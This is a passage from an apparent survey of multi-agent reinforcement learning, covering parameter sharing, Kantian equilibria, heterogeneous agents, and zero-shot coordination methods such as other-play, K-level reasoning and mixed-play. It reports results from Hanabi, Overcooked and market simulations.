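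This does no harm in a common-payoff game. All agents rank the policies the same way, so the universalization test amounts to finding the best plan for the team, including who does what. The difficulty arises when agents' payoffs differ.

One way to restore the test is to choose the policy first and then assign the labels at random. Each player then has the same chance of every role and judges a policy by its average payoff over roles. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation averages 3 and the one-sided policy averages 2.5, so everyone prefers cooperation, as before.

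If lone defection pays 7 instead of 5, assigning different roles raises the average reward. The best policy without labels cooperates five-sixths of the time and earns each player about 3.08, while choosing one player at random to defect and having the other cooperate earns each player 3.5 on average. Training on the summed reward would also find this arrangement. If the players cooperate with separate probabilities p and q, the sum is 2 + 5p + 5q − 6pq, and small differences between p and q grow as they do in the XOR game. But if the labels are permanent, the agent assigned to cooperate receives nothing every time.

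Players can get the same average payoff without labels by drawing random numbers. Both follow the rule "draw a number, and whoever has the higher one defects". The rule doesn't refer to a particular player and gives both the same expected payoff, so each player can sensibly ask whether it would like everyone to follow the rule. The rule is still not a Nash equilibrium, because the player with the lower number gets 0 and would gain by defecting too.

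## What happens when the agents differ in abilities or interests?

Agents with different abilities or interests can share a policy if each agent's observation includes its type. Different abilities mostly create technical problems, such as how one network should control bodies with different actions. Different interests are harder to handle because the agents may disagree about which common policy is best. Training on the average return can leave some agents worse off than if nobody cooperated, but training on individual returns can prevent cooperation altogether.

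### Types and supertypes

Vadori and colleagues describe differences between agents at two levels. An agent's type is a list of numbers that captures its abilities and preferences, and the shared network receives it along with the agent's other observations. A supertype is a probability distribution over types. At the start of each episode, the program draws each agent's type from its supertype, and the type stays fixed until the episode ends. Agent indication is the special case in which an agent's type is always its own ID number.

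Supertypes, unlike fixed labels, make it easy to add agents, because a designer can draw more types from them. The network can also reuse what it learns across similar types, since they usually need similar behaviour. In their later simulation of a currency market, Vadori and colleagues state the underlying assumption that two agents with the same type and history should choose each action with the same probability. They train one network for dealers and another for customers, because the two groups have different actions.

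As before, the score of a policy is its average return over the agents and their possible types.

When agents learn from their own returns, the policy does not have to sacrifice a rare type's returns to improve a common type's. The network receives each agent's type as input, so it can in principle learn a best response for each type. When agents learn from the group's average return, the number of agents of each type matters more. Among ten agents, a change that lowers one agent's return by 8 and raises the other nine agents' returns by 1 each increases the average by 0.1, so training favours it.

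### A market of unlike merchants

Vadori and colleagues tested types in a simulated market with 500 customers and either five or ten merchants. The customers formed ten groups of 50, and each group traded a fixed quantity between 1 and 10. Merchants set their buying and selling prices without seeing competitors' prices.

A merchant's supertype contained up to 12 numbers. Ten gave its chance of being connected to, and so able to trade with, a customer in each group. The other two gave the mean and spread of a penalty that reduced its reward in proportion to the stock it held. Types therefore covered both abilities and interests. The program drew each connection separately in every episode, so a merchant with a 30% chance of reaching each of the 50 customers in a group might reach 13 of them in one episode and 18 in the next.

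Merchant 1 had its own supertype, and all the others shared a second one. The researchers wanted the trained market to meet up to 20 targets at once. In one experiment, merchant 1 had to win at least 15% of the trade and all merchants together at least 80%. Merchant 1's median transaction had to be 9 units, and the other merchants' 5. To meet the targets, a second learning program, the calibrator, adjusted 20 or 23 of the supertype numbers while the merchants were learning, slowly enough for the shared policy to adapt.

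The calibrator came closer to the targets than Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method that tried a new set of supertypes every 100 training rounds. In one experiment, Bayesian optimisation left merchant 1 with a negative reward, although a merchant could always earn zero by doing nothing. Vadori and colleagues attribute this to large jumps in the supertypes, which left the merchants too little time to adapt. When Bayesian optimisation tried a new set about every ten rounds, the merchants sometimes stopped trading. The experiments compared two ways of choosing types, so they don't show whether the merchants would have done better with separate networks.

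Vadori and colleagues also measured how the agents' incentives were related in the currency-market simulation. They split each interaction into a potential part, in which the players' incentives follow a single common function, and a Hamiltonian part, which can make learning go in circles. Between one dealer and one customer who both sought profit, the Hamiltonian part had a weight of about 0.6. When a second dealer joined, the dealer-customer weight fell to 0.2, while the weight between the two dealers was 0.6. The researchers conclude that competition between dealers made the dealer and the customer almost cooperative. However, a zero-sum game can be purely potential, as they note, so a low Hamiltonian weight does not show that two agents' interests agree.

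### Choosing a policy before knowing one's type

Designers often have to choose a policy before they know which situation each agent will face. Emmons and colleagues give the examples of writing laws and programming household robots. As with the taxis of different types, choosing policies in advance is a symmetric game if every agent is equally likely to end up in every situation.

Emmons and colleagues call this the veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and also cite the economist John Harsanyi's 1975 critique of Rawls. Both thinkers asked what arrangement people would choose if they did not know their place in it.

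In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two robots on the same team want a resource that only one can use. Each robot has a high or low need for it, with equal probability, and knows only its own need. The team earns 6 if a high-need robot gets the resource and 4 if a low-need robot does. A robot can be cautious or aggressive:

- If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random.
- If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it.
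- If both are aggressive, they destroy it and the team earns nothing.

A low-need robot should always be cautious. If a high-need robot is aggressive with probability p, the team expects

$$5 + \frac{p}{2} - \frac{3p^2}{2},$$

which is highest at p = 1/6. The paper gives the team's expected payoff as 4.28, but its own payoffs imply 5.04. The published figure must be too low, because two robots that are always cautious already earn 5. The team would earn 5.25 if only one designated robot were ever aggressive, and 5.5 if the robots knew each other's needs.

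These robots have a common payoff, so they agree on the best policy both before and after they learn their types. The veil of ignorance about types matters more when agents have different payoffs.

### An example with unequal costs

Suppose two agents, L and H, each decide whether to contribute to a project. Each contribution adds 3 to both agents' rewards, but contributing subtracts 4 from L's reward and 7 from H's.

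| Who contributes | L's payoff | H's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Only L | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only H | 3 | −4 | −0.5 |

If L contributes with probability x and H with probability y, L's expected payoff is 3y − x and H's is 3x − 4y. The average of the two is x − y/2.

When the agents learn from their individual returns, raising x lowers L's return at a rate of 1 and raising y lowers H's return at a rate of 4, so both probabilities fall to zero and neither agent contributes. When they learn from the average return, x rises and y falls until only L contributes.

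If the network's observations don't include the agents' types, it has to use the same probability p of contributing for both agents. The average return is then p/2, so training on the average teaches both agents to contribute. Adding types to the observations doubles the average from 0.5 to 1, but L then loses 1 instead of gaining 2.

### What would the agents agree to?

The example raises three separate questions: what each agent would want everyone to do, what both would accept before learning their types, and what each would accept afterwards.

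An agent that knows its type and must choose one action for everyone will choose according to its own costs. L wants both to contribute, because it gets 2 instead of 0, and H wants neither to contribute, because it gets 0 instead of −1. The game therefore has no simple Kantian equilibrium. Allowing the policy to depend on type widens the disagreement, since L would then choose "only H contributes" and H would choose "only L contributes".

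Agents can agree more easily before they know their types. If each is equally likely to be L or H, the policy "contribute if you are L" gives both an expected payoff of 1, more than any other common policy. It is therefore a simple Kantian equilibrium of the game in which they choose policies in advance. But it isn't a Nash equilibrium of that game. Not knowing their types makes the game symmetric, but each agent still has an incentive to free-ride, because it does better by never contributing while the other follows the policy.

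Even behind the veil, the choice depends on how the agents weigh risk. Harsanyi argued for the highest average, which here means that only L contributes. Rawls argued for making the worst-off position as good as possible, although he applied this to the basic institutions of a society, not to single interactions. Under his rule, the best of the four outcomes in the table is the one where neither contributes, because nobody then gets less than 0. If the agents may randomise, the best policy under his rule is for L always to contribute and H to contribute four-sevenths of the time, which gives each about 0.71. A designer who trains agents on their average return has in effect chosen Harsanyi's rule.

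Once the agents know their types, L has reason to reject the policy with the highest average, because L gets −1 under that policy and would get 0 if nobody contributed. For L to break even while always contributing, H must contribute at least a third of the time. This lowers the average from 1 to 0.83.

Even then, L could gain 1 by secretly not contributing. H could solve this problem with a binding promise to pay L 2 for contributing. Both would then get 1 if L contributes, and L would get 0 otherwise.

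L's willingness to accept the policy also depends on whom it expects to meet. The example always pairs one L with one H. If the program drew the two types independently, an L agent would meet another L half the time and expect 0.5 from the same policy, which is better than if nobody contributed. Repeated play also helps if the program redraws the types each time, because every agent then averages 1 in the long run. Merchant 1 in the simulated market doesn't benefit from this averaging, because it keeps its supertype in every episode.

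### Equal changes instead of equal actions

Roemer's Kantian equilibria can be used when agents may need to contribute different amounts. Each agent compares the current outcome with what would happen if everyone changed their contribution by the same amount (additive) or by the same factor (multiplicative).

Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be the agents' contributions, which can be any non-negative numbers. They form a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no agent would prefer everyone to multiply their contribution by the same factor:

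$$u_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \ge u_i(r x_1, \ldots, r x_n) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } r \ge 0.$$

The agents' contributions form an additive Kantian equilibrium if no agent would prefer everyone to add the same amount r to their contribution, where r may be negative. If all agents are identical and contribute the same positive amount, either condition gives the simple Kantian equilibrium.

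Suppose L contributes x and H contributes y. Each unit again gives both agents 3, but costs now rise with the size of the contribution, to x²/2 for L and 2y² for H:

$$u_L = 3(x + y) - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2, \qquad u_H = 3(x + y) - 2y^2.$$

We find the multiplicative equilibrium by multiplying both contributions by r and setting the derivative of each agent's payoff with respect to r to zero at r = 1. This gives 3(x + y) = x² for L and 3(x + y) = 4y² for H, so x = 2y, and therefore x = 4.5 and y = 2.25. For the additive equilibrium, we add r to both contributions and set the derivatives to zero at r = 0. An extra unit from everyone adds 6 to each agent's benefit, so L's condition is x = 6 and H's is 4y = 6, which gives y = 1.5.

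| Solution | L contributes | H contributes | L's payoff | H's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 10.13 | 16.88 |
| Multiplicative | 4.5 | 2.25 | 10.13 | 10.13 | 20.25 |
| Additive | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 22.5 |

Both Kantian solutions are Pareto-efficient, but they divide the gains differently. The additive solution has the highest total payoff, but L gets less than in the Nash equilibrium. The multiplicative solution gives both agents the same payoff and leaves H no better off than in the Nash equilibrium. If H's costs were any higher, H would be worse off. Someone therefore has to decide whether "everyone does more" means an equal amount or an equal proportion, and the agents may disagree. Each agent could also gain by being the only one to contribute less, so both solutions require the agents to trust each other.

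Bad outcomes can also satisfy these definitions. Contributing nothing is always a multiplicative equilibrium, because any multiple of zero is zero. In the earlier yes-or-no example, if each agent's action is its probability of contributing, "only L contributes" is an additive equilibrium because L's probability can't rise and H's can't fall. With the roles reversed, the same reasoning makes "only H contributes" an additive equilibrium, even though it has the lowest average payoff of any outcome.

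Kant-Q cannot yet learn either kind of equilibrium. It learns only when all agents take the same action from a finite list, but L and H contribute different amounts in both solutions above. It would have to learn what happens when all agents change their contributions together. A shared random seed might make this possible by giving all agents the same trial factor at each step, but the existing convergence proof would not cover such a method. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the extension a natural next step.

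### Different bodies, one network

Agents that share a goal may still have different actions available to them. A designer can give them all one network by padding the shorter action lists, but the same output may then mean different things for different agents. In StarCraft, for example, the same output could make a marine attack an enemy and a medivac heal an ally.

*Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives each kind of action its own outputs. The shared network scores every action any unit could take, and a mask removes those the current unit can't perform. With 8 allied units and 15 enemies, the network has 29 outputs. Six are for moving, stopping and doing nothing when dead, 8 are for acting on an ally, and 15 are for attacking an enemy. Marines use the first six and the attacks, while medivacs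 use the first six and the actions on allies.

The researchers also trained the network to predict, from one unit's history, how units of the other type would act. They added both changes to MAPPO, a standard policy-gradient method with a shared network. They compared this modified version with ordinary MAPPO and with HAPPO, Kuba and colleagues' method, which gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one at a time. The win rates below are averages over five training runs.

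| Battle | Shared network, separated actions | Ordinary shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 (mixed infantry) | 85% | 93% | 11% |
| 6 marines and 2 medivacs against 15 marines | 85% | 47% | 29% |
| 6 marines and 2 medivacs against 16 marines | 85% | 19% | 0% |
| 8 marines and 3 medivacs against 21 marines | 83% | 38% | 41% |
| 8 marines and 4 medivacs against 23 marines | 74% | 31% | 9% |
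| 12 marines and 4 medivacs against 30 marines | 41% | 2% | 0% |

The new method won far more often in every battle except MMM2, where the ordinary shared network did slightly better. The same changes raised the win rate of QMIX, a Q-learning method, from 13% to 81% in the battle with 8 marines and 4 medivacs. These gains are the combined effect of the separated actions and the prediction task.

Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for separating the actions, but it does not hold. In their example, two groups of N agents earn a reward only if every agent takes the action with its own number. With two agents per group, the best shared policy picks each action with equal probability and has a 1 in 16 chance of success. They claim that giving the two groups separate action lists would raise the success rate to 100%. But the two agents within each group still share a policy and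 nothing distinguishes them, so the success rate stays at 1 in 16. Separating types helps a marine and a medivac act differently, but two marines still need different observations, labels or random numbers to do so.

How much of a network different agents should share also depends on how much of their behaviour can be the same. Marines and medivacs can both use what the network learns about moving around the battlefield. Agents that control different parts of one robot have less in common, which may be why separate networks outperformed a fully shared one in Kim and colleagues' 2026 robot tests.

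## Do conventions learned in self-play work with strangers who share the goal?

Conventions learned in self-play often fail with strangers, even those who share the goal. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left, and it works because others follow it too. Self-play rewards a policy for coordinating with copies of itself, and separate training runs can settle on different conventions. In the card game Hanabi, newer methods produce agents that score almost as well with separately trained partners as with their own copies, but these agents score lower with people and with bots that imitate people.

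Researchers measure the problem with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The aim is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. All the games in this section have a common payoff, so conflicting interests can't explain a failure.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9, but only if both players choose the same lever.

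| Policy | With its own copy | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play: always choose one particular 1.0 lever | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Always choose the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Agents trained by self-play learn to choose one of the nine better levers, but which one depends on chance in training. Agents from two separate runs pick the same lever one time in nine, so their average reward when paired is 0.11.

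The self-play policy does perfectly on the universalization test, since everyone would get 1.0 if everyone chose the fourth lever. But nothing in the rules distinguishes that lever from the other eight that pay 1.0, so a stranger has no reason to choose it. The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can both single out from the payoffs. Choosing it works only if the partner reasons the same way, so it earns nothing with a partner trained by self-play.

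### How other-play works

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes self-play so that a policy can't rely on arbitrary labels. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways to reshuffle the nine 1.0 levers. Each training episode then goes as follows:

1. The program draws a random relabelling for each agent.
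2. Each agent observes the game and chooses an action under its own labels.
3. The program translates the actions back into the original game and returns the common reward.
4. The program updates the policy as in ordinary self-play.

If J(x, y) is the return when policy x plays with policy y, and φ(π) is policy π after relabelling φ, other-play looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\; J(\pi, \varphi(\pi)).$$

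The formula relabels only one partner. Relabelling both in the same way would change nothing, so only the difference between their labels matters.

A policy that always chooses the fourth lever now earns 0.11 in training too, because its partner's fourth lever may be any of the nine. If a policy chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p, its expected reward in training is

$$0.9p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2,$$

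which is 0.9 at p = 1 and 0.11 at p = 0. Both are local maxima, as in the stag hunt, and a gradient method reaches the better one only if p starts above about 11%. A policy that starts by choosing uniformly has p = 10%, so small differences in the starting weights could decide the outcome. Hu and colleagues report that their other-play agents did learn to choose the 0.9 lever, while self-play agents scored 1.0 in training and then failed with one another.

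### Other-play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the other's cards but not its own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to tell its partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The team gets a point for every card it places correctly, up to 25, and the game ends early after three mistakes. The five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the game.

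Hu and colleagues started from SAD, a strong self-play method for Hanabi. In some versions, they also trained the network to predict whether each of its own cards was playable. They trained 12 agents for each version, using four network designs, and paired them in two-player games.

| Training | With its own copy | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
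| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved cross-play scores and barely lowered self-play scores. Card prediction alone improved cross-play even more, although it doesn't involve symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about the cards.

The self-play agents had invented private codes. One used a hint about a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play rules out codes that depend on one colour, but it still allows codes that treat all colours alike. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group.

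Twenty people recruited from a board game club then each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. Teams with the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play bot averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so its good cross-play score did not carry over to people.

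Other-play doesn't always help. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding it to three self-play methods lowered the average cross-play score each time. The drop was largest for SAD, from 14.12 to 11.35, and the other two were small enough to be noise. The table's score for plain SAD is much lower, at 2.52, probably because Hu and colleagues also paired agents with different network designs.

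Yu and colleagues also found that an agent's cross-play score correlates closely (0.87 to 0.91) with how often the stranger would make the same move as the agent's training partner, which, under parameter sharing, is a copy of the agent. They then replaced 20% of the partner's moves with random ones late in training. This raised cross-play scores for all three methods, and it doesn't require the designer to know any symmetries.

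### Choosing a learning algorithm for everyone

Designers who never meet, and so can't agree on a lever, might still agree on a training method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) models this as a game among the designers. Each designer receives the same problem with randomly shuffled labels, runs a learning algorithm on it and enters one of the resulting agents. The agents then play together once.

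A learning algorithm σ can produce different policies in different runs. Leaving out the shuffled labels, self-play scores an algorithm by the first expression below, and the designers' game scores it by the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma}\, J(\pi, \pi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma,\; \pi' \sim \sigma}\, J(\pi, \pi').$$

In the first, both players come from the same training run, while in the second they come from separate runs. Each designer therefore applies the universalization test to the algorithm, asking which one they would most like all designers to use.

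This differs from training an agent to do well with existing partners. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a population of self-play agents in the lever game is to choose among the nine 1.0 levers at random, which earns 0.11. If all designers change their method together, their agents can earn 0.9.

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best algorithm for all designers to use, but their proof assumed that other-play always has a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues give a counterexample, a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other chose.

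The first choice has to be random, because the levers are identical. If the players match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each rule earns 0.5 on average, which is the most other-play can achieve, so training may find either one. If a player who repeats meets a player who switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. If training finds the two rules equally often, separately trained partners average zero.

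Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain why plain other-play's Hanabi scores were more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play.

Treutlein and colleagues propose training several policies with other-play and having every designer choose among them with the same tie-breaking function. The function uses a neural network with random weights, which all designers generate from the same seed. The network assigns a number to the record of each game after the labels are removed, and each designer keeps the policy with the highest average. Choosing among as many as 32 policies brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum in two small games. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function is an optimal algorithm for all designers to use, and that no designer gains by switching to a different one.

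Treutlein and colleagues are still dissatisfied with it, because a shared random seed is an arbitrary convention too. Some tie-breaking rules, such as repeating whatever worked before, are more natural, but a natural rule isn't always available. In their second game, one player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. The best other-play policies use this difference to decide which player should switch levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to randomise, since the choice of player is arbitrary, but randomising gets a lower reward, so an optimal algorithm would never learn it.

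They therefore propose letting designers agree on general ideas but not on seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether agents trained with other-play still cooperate when their training details differ, using a cooperative game called Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of other-play, varying details such as the learning-rate schedule, starting weights and discount factor, and trained each version eight times. They discarded 11 versions whose agents scored below 5 when paired with copies of themselves. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the noise.

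One team wrote all the versions around the same basic algorithm, so the test covered differences in settings but not in how separate teams might interpret an algorithm's description.

### Building up from a random partner

In K-level reasoning, all designers begin from the same starting point instead of listing symmetries. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player learns the best response to level 0, a level-2 player learns the best response to level 1, and so on. A random player's hints carry no hidden message, so the level-1 player has to rely on what the hints literally reveal. In principle, designers who start from the same level 0 should arrive at the same policy.

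Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi, but their level-5 agents averaged only 2.04 points in cross-play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by training all the levels at once instead of one after another. They also trained a final agent to respond to a mixture of all the levels. They estimated how the agents would do with people by pairing them with a bot trained to imitate moves from 208,974 games on a public website.

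| Method | With its own copy | Cross-play | With the imitation bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level, all levels together, with final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Off-belief learning uses a similar idea. An agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed policy (at first a random one), so the moves can't acquire a private meaning.

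When the levels train one at a time, each learns to exploit the fixed habits of the level below. Cui and colleagues tested this by pairing level-5 agents with level-4 agents from other runs. The pairs lost all their lives in about 20% of games after training one level at a time, compared with 0.6% after training all levels together. A partner that keeps changing has fewer stable habits to exploit and exposes the learner to a wider range of situations.

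The other-play agents scored 8.55 with the imitation bot, much less than with one another. That score isn't directly comparable to the 15.75 that Hu and colleagues' bot earned with people, because Cui and colleagues gave no points to a team that lost all its lives, while Hu and colleagues let such teams keep their points.

### Hanabi scores since 2025

Strong randomness during training can also make separate runs compatible. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that a large enough bonus for keeping a policy's choices random makes an idealised policy-gradient method reach the same policy from every starting point, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores. The paper also claims the best cross-play result so far in Hanabi between runs with different seeds, after making the trained policies less random.

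Compatible policies can still perform poorly. In the lever game, a large entropy bonus would make both players choose levers almost uniformly at random, so they would earn about 0.1 whether paired with copies of themselves or with strangers.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger simulated human players. They trained networks to imitate more than 100,000 two-player games from an online Hanabi community, then improved the networks through self-play with a penalty for departing from human moves. Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these bots but can't download the bots, which makes it harder to train an agent specifically for the test. The first two-player results were as follows.

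| Method | Average score with human-like bots |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
| Best response to a small imitation bot | 19.41 |
| Training with a population of self-play agents | 14.01 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the community's conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told them | 5.43 |

The human-like bots averaged 22.76 with one another. Off-belief learning came close without any human data, and it beat methods trained on the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. A best response to a bot trained on the full data scored higher than off-belief learning, at 22.59, so human data can help when there is enough of it.

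DeepSeek-R1, a language model, did better in the three-player game. It scored 14.62 with the conventions, ahead of every other method except the reference agents trained on the full data. Off-belief learning was not included because no trained three-player agent was available. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting and is now an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current language models.

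All the human games came from one community with its own conventions, and the partners were bots. Dizdarević and colleagues did not compare the bots with people in live play and left that to later work.

A high score also doesn't mean that people will like an AI partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that when people played Hanabi with an AI, the team's final score only weakly predicted how much they liked the AI. The AI's self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones, although both scored about the same.

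### Training with diverse conventions

A designer can also prepare an agent for strangers by training it on many conventions, but it is hard to find conventions that really differ. Two pairs of cooks may take different routes around a kitchen, yet a cook from one pair may still work well with a cook from the other.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for conventions that are incompatible with each other. They train the first policy by self-play, and train each later one to score well with a copy of itself and badly with its best partner among the earlier policies.

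A policy trained to get a low cross-play score with an earlier policy can do so by learning to recognise its own copies and sabotaging play with other partners. In Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver meals, a cook might start by putting a plate in an odd place. It then carries on as normal if its partner picks up the plate, and sabotages the meal if not. Sarkar and colleagues call such signals handshakes. A policy with a handshake gets a low cross-play score even if it otherwise cooks exactly as the earlier one does.

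Their remedy is mixed-play. In each mixed-play episode, the program picks a random moment. Until then, it draws the players' moves at random from self-play and cross-play. After that moment, both players use the new policy, and the program rewards them for doing well. A missed handshake no longer shows that the partner is a stranger, so sabotage becomes costly. The full objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi, \pi) - \alpha\, J(\pi, \pi^*) + \beta\, J_M(\pi, \pi^*),$$

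where $J_M$ is the return after the switch in mixed-play, and α and β set the weights of the last two terms.

Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play on a game in which two players move along a line of five places and score by landing on the same one. A perfect score is 2.0, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, the second convention stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games and averaged 1.62 with a copy of itself. With β = 0.5, it scored 2.0 and never stepped off. With β = 1, it scored perfectly with the first convention in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play made the conventions less diverse.

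For Overcooked, the researchers trained a final agent to play well with a copy of itself while imitating the conventions they had found. They then tested four agents with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way.

| Agent | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| Diverse conventions with mixed-play | 3.68 |
| Diverse conventions without mixed-play | 2.48 |
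| Policies that differ in their moves | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, so the best agent did slightly better than the expert.

Knowing many conventions may explain less of the agent's success than the method's name suggests. Sarkar and colleagues checked which convention each person's games most resembled, and for 20 of the 25 people it was the first, which came from ordinary self-play. Yet the self-play agent scored lowest. Mixed-play also puts agents in many unusual situations, which may have taught the best agent to recover when a person did something unexpected.

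### Overcooked across many kitchens

Later work supports this explanation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) expanded self-play training to include situations that might arise with an unknown partner. They found that agents fail with strangers in Overcooked largely because the agents haven't encountered those situations, and concluded that the game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Their new version includes tasks for which wide experience alone isn't enough, some of which require partners to work out a way of communicating while they play.

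Training in many environments is another way to broaden an agent's experience. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a program that generates new Overcooked kitchens. It takes the walls from one of five standard kitchens, places the onions, pots, plates and delivery points at random, and rotates the result. A habit such as always bringing onions from the left is of little use when the pot is in a different place in each kitchen, so training favors general skills. The system runs 10 million training steps a minute on one graphics processor.

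The choice of kitchens and partners matters too. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trains the agent on combinations of kitchen and partner that earn it a low return, so that it practises its weakest cases. In cross-play on five test kitchens, this beat choosing combinations at random. Two older methods did worse than random choice because they rank training cases by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible play. The paper considers regret unsuitable for cooperative games. It scales the scores in each kitchen from 0 to 1, so they can't be compared with the scores Sarkar and colleagues' agents earned with people.

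## How do self-trained agents fare among people with partly opposed interests?

Agents trained only by self-play can do poorly among people whose interests partly conflict with theirs, because they learn to rely on others behaving like copies of themselves. Two-player zero-sum games are the exception, since an agent that reaches an equilibrium is safe against any opponent. In the board game Diplomacy, an agent trained from scratch beat top players one on one but ranked 32nd of 43 in a tournament of seven-player games. Agents trained with a penalty for departing from human play ranked first and third. Self-trained driving policies avoid most collisions in simulation, but they don't reliably give way when a human driver would expect it.

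### Why two-player zero-sum games are safe

Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, so that the second player gets −u(x, y). If x* and y* form a Nash equilibrium, the second player can't gain by leaving y*. Since its gains are the first player's losses, it can't hurt the first player either:

$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every strategy } y.$$

The first player therefore gets at least its equilibrium payoff against anyone, including an agent from another training run. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each move with probability one third averages zero against every opponent.

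The universalization test doesn't help in symmetric zero-sum games. If both players use the same policy, each has an expected payoff of zero, whatever the policy is. The common-policy gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and self-play can improve the policy only because it follows the unilateral gradient.

The guarantee fails when players share interests, because a partner who changes strategy can then hurt both. In the stag hunt from the first section, a partner who switches from stag to hare lowers their own payoff by only 1 but the other hunter's by 14.

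Self-play can also fail in a three-player zero-sum game, as *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows with an example. Player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or each other. An attacker takes 1 point from a victim who is relaxing or attacking player 0. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither gains anything. Their doing so while player 0 relaxes is an equilibrium, because if only one of them switched to attacking player 0, that player would gain 1 point and lose 1. But if both attack player 0, each gains 1 and player 0 loses 2. Defending would have guaranteed player 0 a payoff of zero, but self-play gives it no reason to prefer defending.

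### When the guarantee partly survives

MacQueen and Wright show that self-play retains some protection in games that nearly split into two-player games. In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one strategy and uses it in a separate two-player game with every other player. A player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from these games. The polymatrix game is constant-sum if all the players' total payoffs always add up to the same number. The theory also treats each two-player game as constant-sum.

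Two numbers measure how close a game comes to the safe case. The first, δ, is the largest gap between any player's payoff in the real game and in a constant-sum polymatrix game that approximates it. The second, γ, is the most that a player could gain in any one of the two-player games by changing its strategy there, when all players are at an equilibrium of the whole game. With n players, a strategy learned in self-play can lose at most

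$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

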